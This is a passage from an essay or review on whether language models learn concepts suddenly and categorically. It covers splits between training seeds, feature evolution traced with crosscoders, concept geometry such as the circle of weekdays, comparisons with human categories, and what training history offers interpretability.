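At a share of 10%, some seeds scored 0% on the unambiguous questions and others scored between 80% and 100%. Runs on the 90% and 100% mixtures also fell into two groups. Not every run learned the hierarchical rule, even on the data that most favoured it, and the researchers suspect that those sentences were not varied enough. The split also appeared when they measured loss, and a dip test supported it.

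These results differ in one respect from the pattern in the first table, where the mean rises gradually while the most common score jumps. Here the mean jumped too, from near zero to about 80%, when the share of center-embedded sentences reached 10%. If failed runs score zero, a mean of 80% requires at least 80% of the runs to have some success, because no run can score above 100%. The chance of success must therefore have risen from almost nothing to at least 0.8 between two neighbouring mixtures. The figures show no sign of a slow change in the odds, though how abrupt the change was depends on how far apart the mixtures were.

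The results from smaller models are more direct evidence against categorical learning. With a 90% share of center-embedded sentences, most six-layer models scored 100%, and a few scored 0%. Three-layer models formed a single group around 70%, and only a few reached 100%. Zhao and colleagues think three layers are too few to learn either rule properly.

That may be right, but it means that "either knows or doesn't know" describes only models above a certain size. Below that size, nearly every seed partly succeeded, whereas in the addition task, models below the threshold failed completely. Seeds split into two groups above the threshold in both cases, but the argument so far doesn't let us predict whether smaller models will fail or partly succeed.

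The three-layer models' cluster around 70% looks more like a shared partial solution than a sign of instability. The models may still have been swinging between the rules when training ended, as the unstable runs in Qin and colleagues' experiments were, but runs stopped at random points in such swings would probably have widely scattered scores. The models might instead apply the hierarchical rule to some sentence structures and not to others. Scoring each structure separately would show whether they do this or have a weak preference for the rule across all structures.

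### Runs that fail and runs that are late

Identical recipes could produce separate groups in at least two ways. Each run could settle on one of several competing solutions and stay there. Or all runs could be moving toward the same solution, but some might not reach it before training stops.

The second explanation needs very little machinery. Suppose that a model acquires an ability in one quick step, and that the time of the step is random. If the step is equally likely to happen at any moment, the share of runs that have made it by time *T* is

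1 − *e*^(−*T*/*m*)

where *m* is the average wait. If the average wait is twice as long as training, 39% of the runs will have the ability at the end. If it equals the length of training, 63% will, and if it is half as long, 86% will. Larger models that learn faster would thus have a gradually better chance of success. Few runs would score in between, because only those caught in the middle of the step would.

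The random timing that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia models fits this account well. They present it as confirming what Zhao and colleagues had found about seeds. But they scored each finished model only as having an ability or lacking it, and a score with only two values will sort any set of models into two groups. Their continuous measure, the probability of the right token, does jump, but each curve they plot follows a single run, so it doesn't show whether different runs form two groups. A histogram of the final probabilities from many more than ten seeds per size would test this better.

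Sudden learning doesn't split the runs into separate groups if none of them learns late. BERT's grammar improved abruptly, but at nearly the same time for every seed, so every run had improved by the end of training.

For question formation, it is less convincing that the failed runs just needed more training. Murty and colleagues found that some runs switch to the hierarchical rule long after they have mastered the training data, but Zhao and colleagues trained for 600,000 steps and still ended with both groups. But their learning rate fell steadily throughout training, so the later updates were small, and a model that had not switched by then may have had little chance to. Restarting some failed runs with a higher learning rate would help to separate the explanations. Runs that were only late should eventually switch, while runs that had settled on a competing solution should mostly keep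 it.

The distinction matters for Saphra's argument because two stable, competing solutions would mean the groups reflect a lasting difference in what the models learned. If the failed runs are only late, however, the groups would merge with enough training, and their separation would be evidence only that learning is sudden.

### Fifty runs on ordinary text

The experiments with the clearest splits used artificial tasks or partly reset models. PolyPythias, the collection of fifty runs that Baherwani and colleagues used, makes it possible to look for splits in models trained entirely on ordinary text. For each model size, van der Wal and colleagues assembled ten runs on the same 300 billion tokens of English text. Each run's seed determined its starting weights and how the documents were shuffled and packed into batches.

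The researchers describe training as "largely stable". Models of the same size trained with different seeds scored about the same on four multiple-choice or word-prediction benchmarks that the models could handle at all. To find outliers, the researchers standardised the scores at each size and picked out runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. Only two of the fifty runs qualified, both with 410-million-parameter models.

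That rule would not detect an even split. If five seeds scored 0% and five scored 100%, the standard deviation would be 50 points and every run would be one standard deviation from the mean. But a split that extreme would have been obvious in their accuracy plots, which show little variation between seeds.

The two outliers formed their own group because something went wrong in training, causing their loss to spike and their performance to drop suddenly. The researchers summarised each checkpoint by statistics of the weights, such as their overall size and variance, and fitted a model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs moved through the states in order. The outliers left this path long before their scores got worse, and later returned to earlier states. Separate groups of runs can therefore result from a training failure unrelated to whether a model acquired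 some concept.

Similar scores also hid many different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two seeds chose the same option with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so at a kappa of 0.5, two models with almost identical scores would give the same answer on only 62.5% of questions.

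Many small splits could produce this pattern, if the model from each seed learns a different selection of facts but ends up with about the same total. Slight random differences on questions where every model is unsure could also produce it. Sorting the questions by the models' confidence would help distinguish these explanations, because models that have learned different facts should disagree confidently.

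These benchmarks were also poorly suited to detecting the kind of split that Zhao and colleagues describe, which should appear when models are just large enough to learn an ability. On four of the eight tests, every model did no better than chance, and on the others the models improved fairly steadily.

### Models that grow apart and back together

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same collection to follow how much the runs disagree during training. They took five seeds per size and compared the models' full sets of predictions for 4,662 tokens of text. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two models with probabilities *p* and *q* is

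sum over all possible next tokens of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

The divergence between two models' predictions is zero when the predictions are identical. If one model gives "is" a probability of 0.9 and "are" 0.1, and another gives the reverse, the divergence is 1.76.

They found four phases:

| Training steps | What happened between seeds |
|---|---|
| Up to 16 | All models gave every token nearly the same probability |
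| 16 to 256 | The models became much more alike as they learned how common each word is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They moved sharply apart as they began to use context |
| After 2,000 | Larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did |

During the third phase, every model got better at predicting the text, but the models became less alike. This is possible because they all started from the same crude guess and then improved on it in different ways. Random timing would produce a similar pattern. The runs would separate when some had learned a use of context that others hadn't, then come together again as the slower ones caught up.

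Other explanations are also possible. The learning rate was still rising for most of the third phase, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that this may have distorted the early results. Induction heads also formed as the fourth phase began, and the researchers think these may make the models' predictions more stable.

Models with different seeds ended up close together on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare words they differed more at the end of training than before it began. The same broad phases appeared when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the later phases also appeared in MultiBERTs.

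None of this shows whether the models form groups, since the measure is an average over pairs. Suppose half of a large set of runs strongly prefer "is" and half strongly prefer "are", as in the example above. Half of all pairs would have a divergence of 1.76 and half would have none, for an average of 0.88. Runs that all differed moderately from each other could have the same average. With five seeds, it would be hard to distinguish these two cases even word by word.

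Smaller comparisons also suggest that seeds make little difference to broad measures:

- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports grammar scores for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model that span only 1.6 points on BLiMP.
- In *From Parallels to Divergence*, the typical gap between the best and worst of three seeds was even smaller than the average suggests, with a median of 0.020 on the scale from 0 to 1.
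- *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds that small models from different seeds share the same large-scale internal organisation, with some unexplained differences in detail.
- *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) compares five seeds of a small model. The standard deviation of the loss was about 0.01 on general web text but 0.17 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

The last result is expected if averaging over a lot of text hides differences on particular tasks, but a standard deviation can't show whether those differences form groups. Most of these comparisons would also often miss a rare outcome. If a tenth of runs failed to learn something, three runs with different seeds would all succeed 73% of the time.

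A better test would use many seeds of a larger model and an ability that models of that size are only beginning to show. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten 7-billion-parameter models that another team trained on 210 billion tokens each, but the intermediate checkpoints are not public. Ten runs would be too few to trace the shape of a distribution, but enough to find out whether an ability that looks abrupt across published models is present in some runs of the same model and missing in others.

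## Whether concepts inside a trained model have sharp boundaries

A model can learn a concept suddenly even if its representation of that concept has no sharp boundaries. For example, it might learn to represent the size of animals within a few hundred training steps, with mice, dogs, horses and elephants spread along a scale that has no natural dividing point. Sharp boundaries can also form gradually, and a model's internal activity for singular and plural nouns might start out mixed together and drift apart throughout training until a wide gap separates the two groups.

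Most of the evidence so far, including the hidden breakthroughs, is about when models learn. Researchers have to look at how a trained model represents intermediate cases to find out whether its concepts have sharp boundaries.

### Directions with graded strength

When a model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers, 768 of them in Pythia-160M. Researchers treat the list as a point in 768-dimensional space and look for directions in which the point moves when some property of the input changes. A feature's strength is how far the point lies along its direction.

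If a model's activity for each word consisted of only two numbers, the direction for "plural" might be (0.8, 0.6). A word with activity (3, 1) would then have a strength of 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0 along that direction, and a word with activity (1, 0.5) would have a strength of 1.1. Any value in between is possible, so the direction alone doesn't separate singular from plural. A boundary exists only if words cluster at separate strengths, or if later layers respond abruptly when the strength passes some level.

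Many researchers think that models store more features than they have dimensions, by giving them directions at nearly right angles to one another. To pull these apart, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of numbers from just a few of them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe what it minimises as

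squared error of the reconstruction + λ × number of active features

where λ sets the penalty for each active feature. (In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother substitute.) The penalty makes most features exactly zero on most words, so a typical feature looks like a concept that applies to a few words and not at all to the rest.

Some of that sharpness comes from the method, because many dictionaries learn a cut-off for each feature and set any strength below it to zero. With a cut-off of 1, strengths of 1.1 and 0.9 become 1.1 and 0, so a small difference becomes a large one. Scoring answers only as right or wrong causes the same distortion.

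### Following features through training

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a related method to follow features from checkpoint to checkpoint. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint would be hard to compare, because nothing makes the fifth feature in one correspond to the fifth in another. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. For each word, it reads the activity at every checkpoint and produces a single list of strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. It then rebuilds the activity at each checkpoint *t*:

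activity at *t* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁(*t*) + *f*₂*d*₂(*t*) + … + a constant

The strengths are shared across checkpoints, but each feature has a separate direction, *d*(*t*), at each one. If a feature doesn't exist yet at a checkpoint, the sparsity penalty shrinks its direction there to almost nothing. The length of *d*(*t*) therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect each feature's activity at each checkpoint. The probes tended to make fewer errors when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

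Researchers trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each. Some features were already present in the random starting weights. These dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form at about step 1,000 and peaked at many different times. Some formed gradually and others abruptly. Once formed, most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints.

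Around step 1,000, most feature directions also rotated by almost 90 degrees. They kept rotating slowly after that, but at the end of training they still clearly resembled the directions from just after the large rotation. *Capsule Lens* (2026) reports that concept directions also rotate substantially during the training of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. So a model can keep a concept while gradually changing how the concept is represented.

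Ge and colleagues divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. In the statistical phase, the model learned how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. Its loss fell quickly, approaching the lowest value these statistics allow, although few features had formed. In the feature-learning phase, the model reduced the loss further by building features. The researchers found the same turning point between phases in two more seeds of Pythia-160M, and a similar one in a GPT-2 model.

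Step 1,000 may be less significant than it appears, because Pythia's learning rate was still rising then, which Fehlauer and colleagues warned could distort early results. The checkpoints around that step are also hundreds of steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31 across 100 features that Claude Sonnet 4 scored for complexity). *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clearer thresholds, in both training time and model size, for features that represent categories of meaning. These thresholds are evidence about when a model acquires a category, but not about how sharp the category's boundaries are.

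Ge and colleagues also looked for the features behind subject-verb agreement in phrases like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that recognise phrases like "near the desk" and where they end. Several of these features were the biggest contributor to the right answer at different times. Deleting a few tens of features disrupted agreement, and keeping only a few tens preserved it.

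Agreement here depends on a changing set of features that appeared at different times, which makes it hard to find the rule as a single item inside the model. The model could still follow the rule consistently, but checking for one feature wouldn't confirm that.

### Concepts that split

A crosscoder can make a gradual change look sudden. Its feature strengths are shared across checkpoints, so a feature has to respond to roughly the same words at every checkpoint. If a model slowly changes which words a concept applies to, the crosscoder can only represent this as one feature fading out and another taking over.

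Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all responded to long stretches of repeated text. Each existed during its own part of training, and appeared and disappeared abruptly. At nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000, exactly one feature for this concept was active. Larger dictionaries divided the same history into more features. The researchers think the model was refining what the concept responds to. They say such splitting is rare and mostly affects features that are active very often.

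Whether a concept has sharp boundaries may matter for dating when a model learned it. In Pythia-6.9B, features linked to induction mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, whereas Fehlauer and colleagues found that induction heads formed at around step 2,000 in smaller Pythia models. Some of the late features could be refinements of earlier ones.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar broadening. Early features in its models detected particular word pieces, such as the "ans" in "vans". Later features detected whole groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and the broadening continued after accuracy had levelled off. A test score would therefore not reflect all of the change in what the concept covers.

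Splitting also occurs within a single finished model. A small dictionary might have one feature for birds, while a larger one has separate features for songbirds, seabirds and poultry. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tests whether some dictionary size gives the true list of concepts, meaning a complete list of concepts that don't divide further.

The first test moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features improve the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The second test trains another sparse autoencoder on the larger dictionary's feature directions. Many of these are combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, much as a feature for robins might combine "bird", "red" and "garden". So the larger dictionary's features aren't basic units.

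These results are evidence against a single correct list of concepts, and they mean that the number of concepts a researcher finds depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. They don't show that the concepts have fuzzy boundaries, since "bird" and "seabird" could both be sharp.

### Degrees of having a concept

Even when a dictionary finds a feature, the model may not use it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) compares eight checkpoints at each of six model sizes and concludes that internal representations become readable before they become causal, so for a while a probe can detect a concept that researchers can't yet use to steer the model's output.

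Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested how much of a model's activity its predictions depend on. At several layers and eight checkpoints in each of seven models, they

1. split the activity into components, using four standard mathematical methods,
2. gave each component a dial between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept in full),
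3. adjusted the dials to preserve a chosen target, with a penalty for keeping too much,
4. and put the result back into the model to see how its predictions changed.

The dials kept a median of 73% of the available total across the models when the target was the activity itself, but only 6.6% when the target was the model's predictions. In the second case, the predictions changed little and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, even though the error in reconstructing the activity was 0.96, on a scale where 1 is as bad as replacing everything with the average. Most of the variation that a dictionary would be used to describe therefore made little difference to the prediction of the next word.

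This is a useful warning for anyone counting concepts, because a long list of features may contain many that hardly affect the output. It doesn't show when any particular concept starts to matter, and Bernas and colleagues say they did not estimate this or match components between checkpoints. The disturbance from the dials grew during training in three Pythia models but shrank in EuroBERT-210M.

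Researchers can also look for all-or-nothing concepts by teaching a model many new ones and comparing how well it learns each. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) took facts about real concepts, such as "a dog has four legs", and replaced the concepts' names with invented ones. They then trained existing models on these facts and measured how much the score for the right answer rose for each of 500 concepts.

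The results formed one wide peak, rather than the two groups expected if models learned each concept either fully or not at all. However, each concept's result was an average over several facts, and averaging could hide all-or-nothing learning of each fact, as it could in Zhao and colleagues' training losses.

Similar concepts also interfered with each other. GPT-2 Large gave the right answers an average probability of 0.76 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 least similar ones, but only 0.58 alongside the 100 most similar. If the model stored each concept separately, similarity should have mattered less.

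### Categories as shapes

The main case for categories inside models comes from geometry. A model can represent a pair of opposites, such as male and female, as two ends of one direction, but "animal" has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) studied concepts without opposites in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. According to a summary in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), they found that a model represents each one as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A category with several members corresponds to a shape with one member at each corner. The shape is usually a simplex, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four.

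*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) explains that right angles encode the hierarchy between broader and narrower categories. The differences between the narrower categories are at right angles to the direction for the broader one. In an invented example, the direction for "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "bird" is at (2, 1, 0) and "fish" is at (2, 0, 1). Both have a strength of 2 along the animal direction. Moving from bird to fish changes only the other two numbers, so the model can switch from one to the other without lowering its confidence that the thing is an animal.

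*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds a similar arrangement for human languages. Three Germanic languages form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron, roughly at right angles to the direction for the Germanic family. The distances between the corners reflect how similar the languages are, so the representation is graded as well as categorical.

A simplex alone is weak evidence of categories. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random points almost always form a simplex, and random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. The geometry is evidence of categories only if real categories fit the pattern better than random groups of words do.

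A shape whose corners represent the members of a category is weak evidence about boundaries, because the model may or may not use the space between the corners. Neural collapse comes closer to sharp boundaries. In networks trained to sort inputs into classes, the final-layer representations of each class converge on a separate corner of a simplex. Researchers have extended this theory to language models by treating the next word as a class. But many words can follow a given text, with different probabilities, so the same text can belong to several classes.

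The arrangement might also come directly from the training text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes it to how often words appear together. Co-occurrence is a matter of degree, so this explanation doesn't require the model to have all-or-nothing categories.

### Circles, curves and the space between days

Engels and colleagues found features that need more than one direction to represent. For example, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order, and do the same with the months.

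They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if it can't be broken down into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude fail this test if they vary independently, because a model could store them as two features. Dog breeds fail it if they never occur together, because each breed could be a separate feature. A circle passes because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both nonzero.

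This offers one explanation for feature splitting. Training pushes a sparse autoencoder toward using one direction at a time, but describing a point on a circle takes two. So the autoencoder tends to learn many directions around the circle, each covering a small part. A list of its features would then contain many separate items where the model has one connected structure. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping autoencoder features with similar directions.

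The researchers also showed that models use the circles. When asked which day comes some number of days after another, Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activity with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a question about that other day. GPT-2 also has a circle, but it got only 8 questions right, about as many as it would by guessing.

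Engels and colleagues noticed that the days mostly sat at seven separate points on the circle, with nothing between them. This suggests sharp units, although a point on a circle could move smoothly from Monday to Tuesday. But they also found that "very early on Monday" shifted a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, and took this as evidence that the circle represents continuous time.

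Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that interpretation, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They first moved the activity for a day around the circle in equal steps, at an early layer. The model's output changed slowly near each of the seven days and quickly in between.

They then looked for something that would naturally occupy the gaps:

| What might lie between two days | What happened |
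|---|---|
| Time of day | Clock times moved a day by at most 6°, while neighbouring days were at least 44° apart. Phrases about the weather moved it about as far. |
| Uncertainty about the day | The activity moved towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days. It did not move around towards the other. |
| Something else in ordinary text | In excerpts from web pages, the context shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the days formed seven clusters. |

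The model did represent the time of day, but mostly in another direction. Moving the model's activity halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equal move along the direction that separates "late" from "early" changed it by one to two hours.

These experiments are the best evidence so far for sharp boundaries inside a language model. The model seems to represent the day of the week as one of seven separate options, while its certainty about the day varies by degrees. The same representation can therefore accurately be called discrete or graded, depending on which property one measures.

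This result may not generalise. The staircase was much smoother when the researchers moved the activity at a late layer. The model's scores for the names of the days accounted for part but not all of the pattern. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the week has seven distinct days, so the result may not hold for something continuous, such as colour.

Numbers are a useful comparison because they have an order and a size. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) describes curved representations of counts, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report that models represent numbers along a helix.

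A curve can be more useful to a model than a straight line. The final scores are weighted sums of the activity, and along a straight line a weighted sum either rises all the way, falls all the way or stays constant. It can never be highest in the middle, so no score could single out the number 5. If the model instead places each number *n* at the point (*n*, *n*²), it can use the score 10*n* − *n*². This is 24 for 4, 25 for 5 and 24 for 6. (A real model's curve will have a different shape, but the principle is the same.)

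The model can then pick out exactly 5 while still representing 4 and 6 as close to it. A dictionary might list "5" as a separate feature. That would correctly reflect the model's ability to tell 5 from its neighbours, but it would leave out the order of the numbers, which the model may need for arithmetic.

### Whether people think in discrete categories

The third premise of Saphra's argument is that people think in categories, so a model with categories would be easier for them to understand. Classic psychology experiments on human categories only partly support this premise.

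In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of a category each item was. They rated robins as typical birds, and oranges as more typical fruits than squash. Rosch's prototype theory holds that people organise a category around its best examples instead of a list of features that all members share.

A category can have a sharp boundary even if some members are more typical than others. People can agree that a penguin is an unusual bird while being certain that it is a bird. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978) tested the boundary more directly by asking about membership as well as typicality, and found that membership is also a matter of degree. For example, a dress is clearly clothing, but a bandage is less clearly so.

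In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) combined these experiments into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories and compared the human judgements with more than 40 language models. They sorted each model's representations of the items into as many groups as people had used. They measured how closely the model's groups matched the human ones using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance-level overlap and 1 for identical groups. The average across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large scored 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times its size.

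The models therefore group things roughly as people do. But the sorting method always returns the requested number of groups, even when the items are spread evenly, so the result doesn't show that there are gaps between the categories.

Agreement on typicality was much weaker. The researchers compared people's typicality ratings for each item with how close the item was to its category's name in the model. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT, but below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. Those models still place some birds closer to "bird" than others, but in a different order from the human one. Distance to the category's name is only one way of measuring typicality, and a model might represent typicality differently.

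Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people, who keep more detail. But their comparison favours the models, because part of the efficiency score is how spread out the items in each group are in the model's own space. The sorting method is designed to make that spread small, while the people who defined the human categories had no access to that space.

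They also followed the categories through training in OLMo-7B, an open model with 57 checkpoints. Agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 over the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and then improved slowly. The best agreement moved from layer 29 to layer 23. Broad categories formed early in this model, but over a far longer period than the breakthroughs in BERT took.

People sort things into categories easily, but their categories have uncertain edges, and some members are better examples than others. A model with perfectly sharp concepts would differ from people in that respect. It might still be easier to understand because its behaviour would be simple enough for a short description to cover without exceptions, not because it resembled human thought.

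Colours vary continuously, yet speakers of a language mostly agree on which ones to call "green". In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky had language models repeatedly learn and pass on artificial colour-naming systems that began as random. The systems moved towards the efficient trade-off between simplicity and precision found in human languages, though only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the full human range. A model could therefore use colour words much as people do even if its internal representation of colour has no boundaries.

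## What interpretability gains if learning is categorical

Interpretability researchers usually study a finished model. They find a component that seems to track some concept, switch it off and see what gets worse. Saphra wants them to also use evidence from the history of a training run and from the differences between runs. Both should be more informative if abilities arrive suddenly and if each run clearly has an ability or lacks it.

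### Structures left over from earlier in training

Switching off a component shows that the finished model relies on it, but not what it does. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra imagined a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron might handle French, or it might interact with so many other parts that removing it causes unrelated damage. In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient, she argues that without a system's history it is hard to "distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis".

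Researchers can mistake a vestigial structure, which mattered early in training but no longer does, for an important one. Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, where some neurons are class-selective, meaning that they respond much more strongly to one class, such as cats, than to others. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the network relies on its cat neurons to recognise cats.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the training loss that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. Discouraging it raised one network's accuracy by over 2%. In another, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, but removing nearly all of it lowered accuracy by about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network worse. Saphra's summary in the interview, that performance improves without these neurons, fits the first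 network better than the second.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first few passes through the training data, then quickly subsided. Removing individual selective neurons did much more damage during that early peak than later. The paper concludes that these neurons help training get started and then remain as a vestige. This is hard to reconcile fully with the earlier result, since a network that needs selective neurons early on should perform worse when training discourages them from the start. Perhaps networks can also get started without them.

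These experiments support studying training in general, but they provide little evidence about whether language models learn categorically, because selectivity is a matter of degree and the networks process images.

Sudden learning helps researchers match a structure to an ability. A structure that grows slowly throughout training will correlate with almost every ability that does the same. But if an ability appears during an interval lasting 1% of training, an unrelated structure that forms at a random time has only about a 1% chance of forming in that interval.

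But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, several kinds of attention head, including induction heads and heads that track grammar, can specialise in the same part of training. The review adds that a sudden gain can come from many heads that each develop gradually, in which case no single head's development coincides with the gain. Timing can narrow the list of candidates, but to identify the cause, researchers still have to intervene in training, as Chen and colleagues did when they suppressed BERT's syntactic attention structure.

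An explanation of one checkpoint may also not hold for the next. According to the review, the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same.

### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

If models with identical training learn different rules, researchers can look for an internal difference that correlates with the rule learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, including Saphra, tried this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), using only ordinary examples, on which the rules agree.

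The models had to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. The training strings fit two rules. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires each closing bracket to come after its matching opening bracket.

| String | Equal numbers? | Properly nested? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Training |
| `((()` | No | No | Training |
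| `())(` | Yes | No | Out-of-distribution test only |

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, varying the number of layers from one to three, the number of heads, and the strength of weight decay. For each combination of settings, they trained 15 models with different starting weights and data orders. Every model got at least 99% of new ordinary strings right.

They then looked at where each head attended when the model reached the end of an ordinary string. A position counted as a violation if more brackets had closed than opened by that point. Some heads consistently separated the violations from the other positions by giving one group more attention. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

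No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most test strings. Of the deeper models that did so, 68% had a hierarchical head.

The result was weaker for question formation. Li and colleagues trained 79 models that differed essentially only in their seed, and looked for heads that attend to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% (about 45) followed the hierarchical rule. Since 85% of the models that followed the rule had the head, about 8 of the 20 models without it also followed the rule. Predicting from the head would be right for about 57 of the 79 models, compared with 53 for predicting "hierarchical" every time.

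The researchers also tested predictions on held-out bracket models. Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a random model that follows the nesting rule above a random one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the prediction used | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
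| Only depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, they predicted the rule best on their own, so there was no need to look inside the models. Attention helped predict it when the combination of depth and weight decay was new. But general statistics unrelated to nesting, such as the largest attention weight, worked at least as well as the heads defined with the rule in mind. Successful prediction is therefore not enough to show that a researcher has found the right concept.

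### A head can predict a rule without producing it

Li and colleagues also made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, to find out whether the attention patterns produced the rule. This lowered test accuracy in models whose heads always favoured violations, but raised it in models with "sign-matching" heads, which favour violations only when the string's last position is itself a violation. Sign-matching heads were just as strongly linked to the nesting rule, but seemed to interfere with it.

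They conclude that an internal pattern can predict a rule and still work against it. But this reversal appeared when they classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified heads by behaviour on ordinary strings, as they had for the predictions, equalising attention tended to lower test accuracy for both types of head. A quarter of the sign-matching heads had switched to consistently favouring violations on the test strings.

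The question-formation models are a simpler example of prediction without causation. Disabling the heads in the 59 models that had them changed average test accuracy by less than one percentage point. The heads may be by-products of learning the hierarchical rule, or other components may compensate for their loss.

The bracket experiment also shows a weakness in the usual method of switching off parts of a model. Equalising attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on the test strings. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings could wrongly conclude that attention hardly mattered.

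Li and colleagues defend their approach on instrumentalist grounds, arguing that a scientific concept is good enough if it predicts what will happen, whether or not it describes the true mechanism. They compare it to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without editing a gene. This is reasonable for flagging models that might fail, but less adequate for repairing them, because changing a by-product of the rule a model has learned won't change the rule.

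### How categorical the bracket models are

The researchers plotted the models by their answers to the test strings and saw separate clusters, which they take as evidence that rule-following is categorical. The scores in their appendices are less clearly separated. Of the 90 two-layer models, 15 scored at least 90% by the nesting rule and about two scored below 20%, which leaves more than 70 in between. Of the 90 three-layer models, 13 scored at least 90% and 20 scored below 10%. Only three of the 270 models applied the nesting rule to every test string.

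A prediction with only two possible outcomes doesn't distinguish models with intermediate scores from those at the extremes. When Li and colleagues calculated how often hierarchical heads coincided with the nesting rule, they counted any model above 50% as following the rule, so a model at 55% counted the same as one at 100%.

The plot also showed a third cluster, of 18 one-layer models that classified a test string as valid if its first bracket was an opening one and invalid otherwise. They can't have relied on this shortcut for ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from earlier in training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Many other one-layer models seemed to pass through the same stage during training, but the shortcut survived only in models trained without weight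 decay.

If that is right, a vestige can be harmless in every ordinary test and still control what a model does with unusual input. Researchers would then have a practical reason to look for vestiges, besides avoiding mistaken explanations.

### Rules in separate regions of the loss

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared runs without looking at attention. They took two trained models, A and B, and mixed their weights:

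mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

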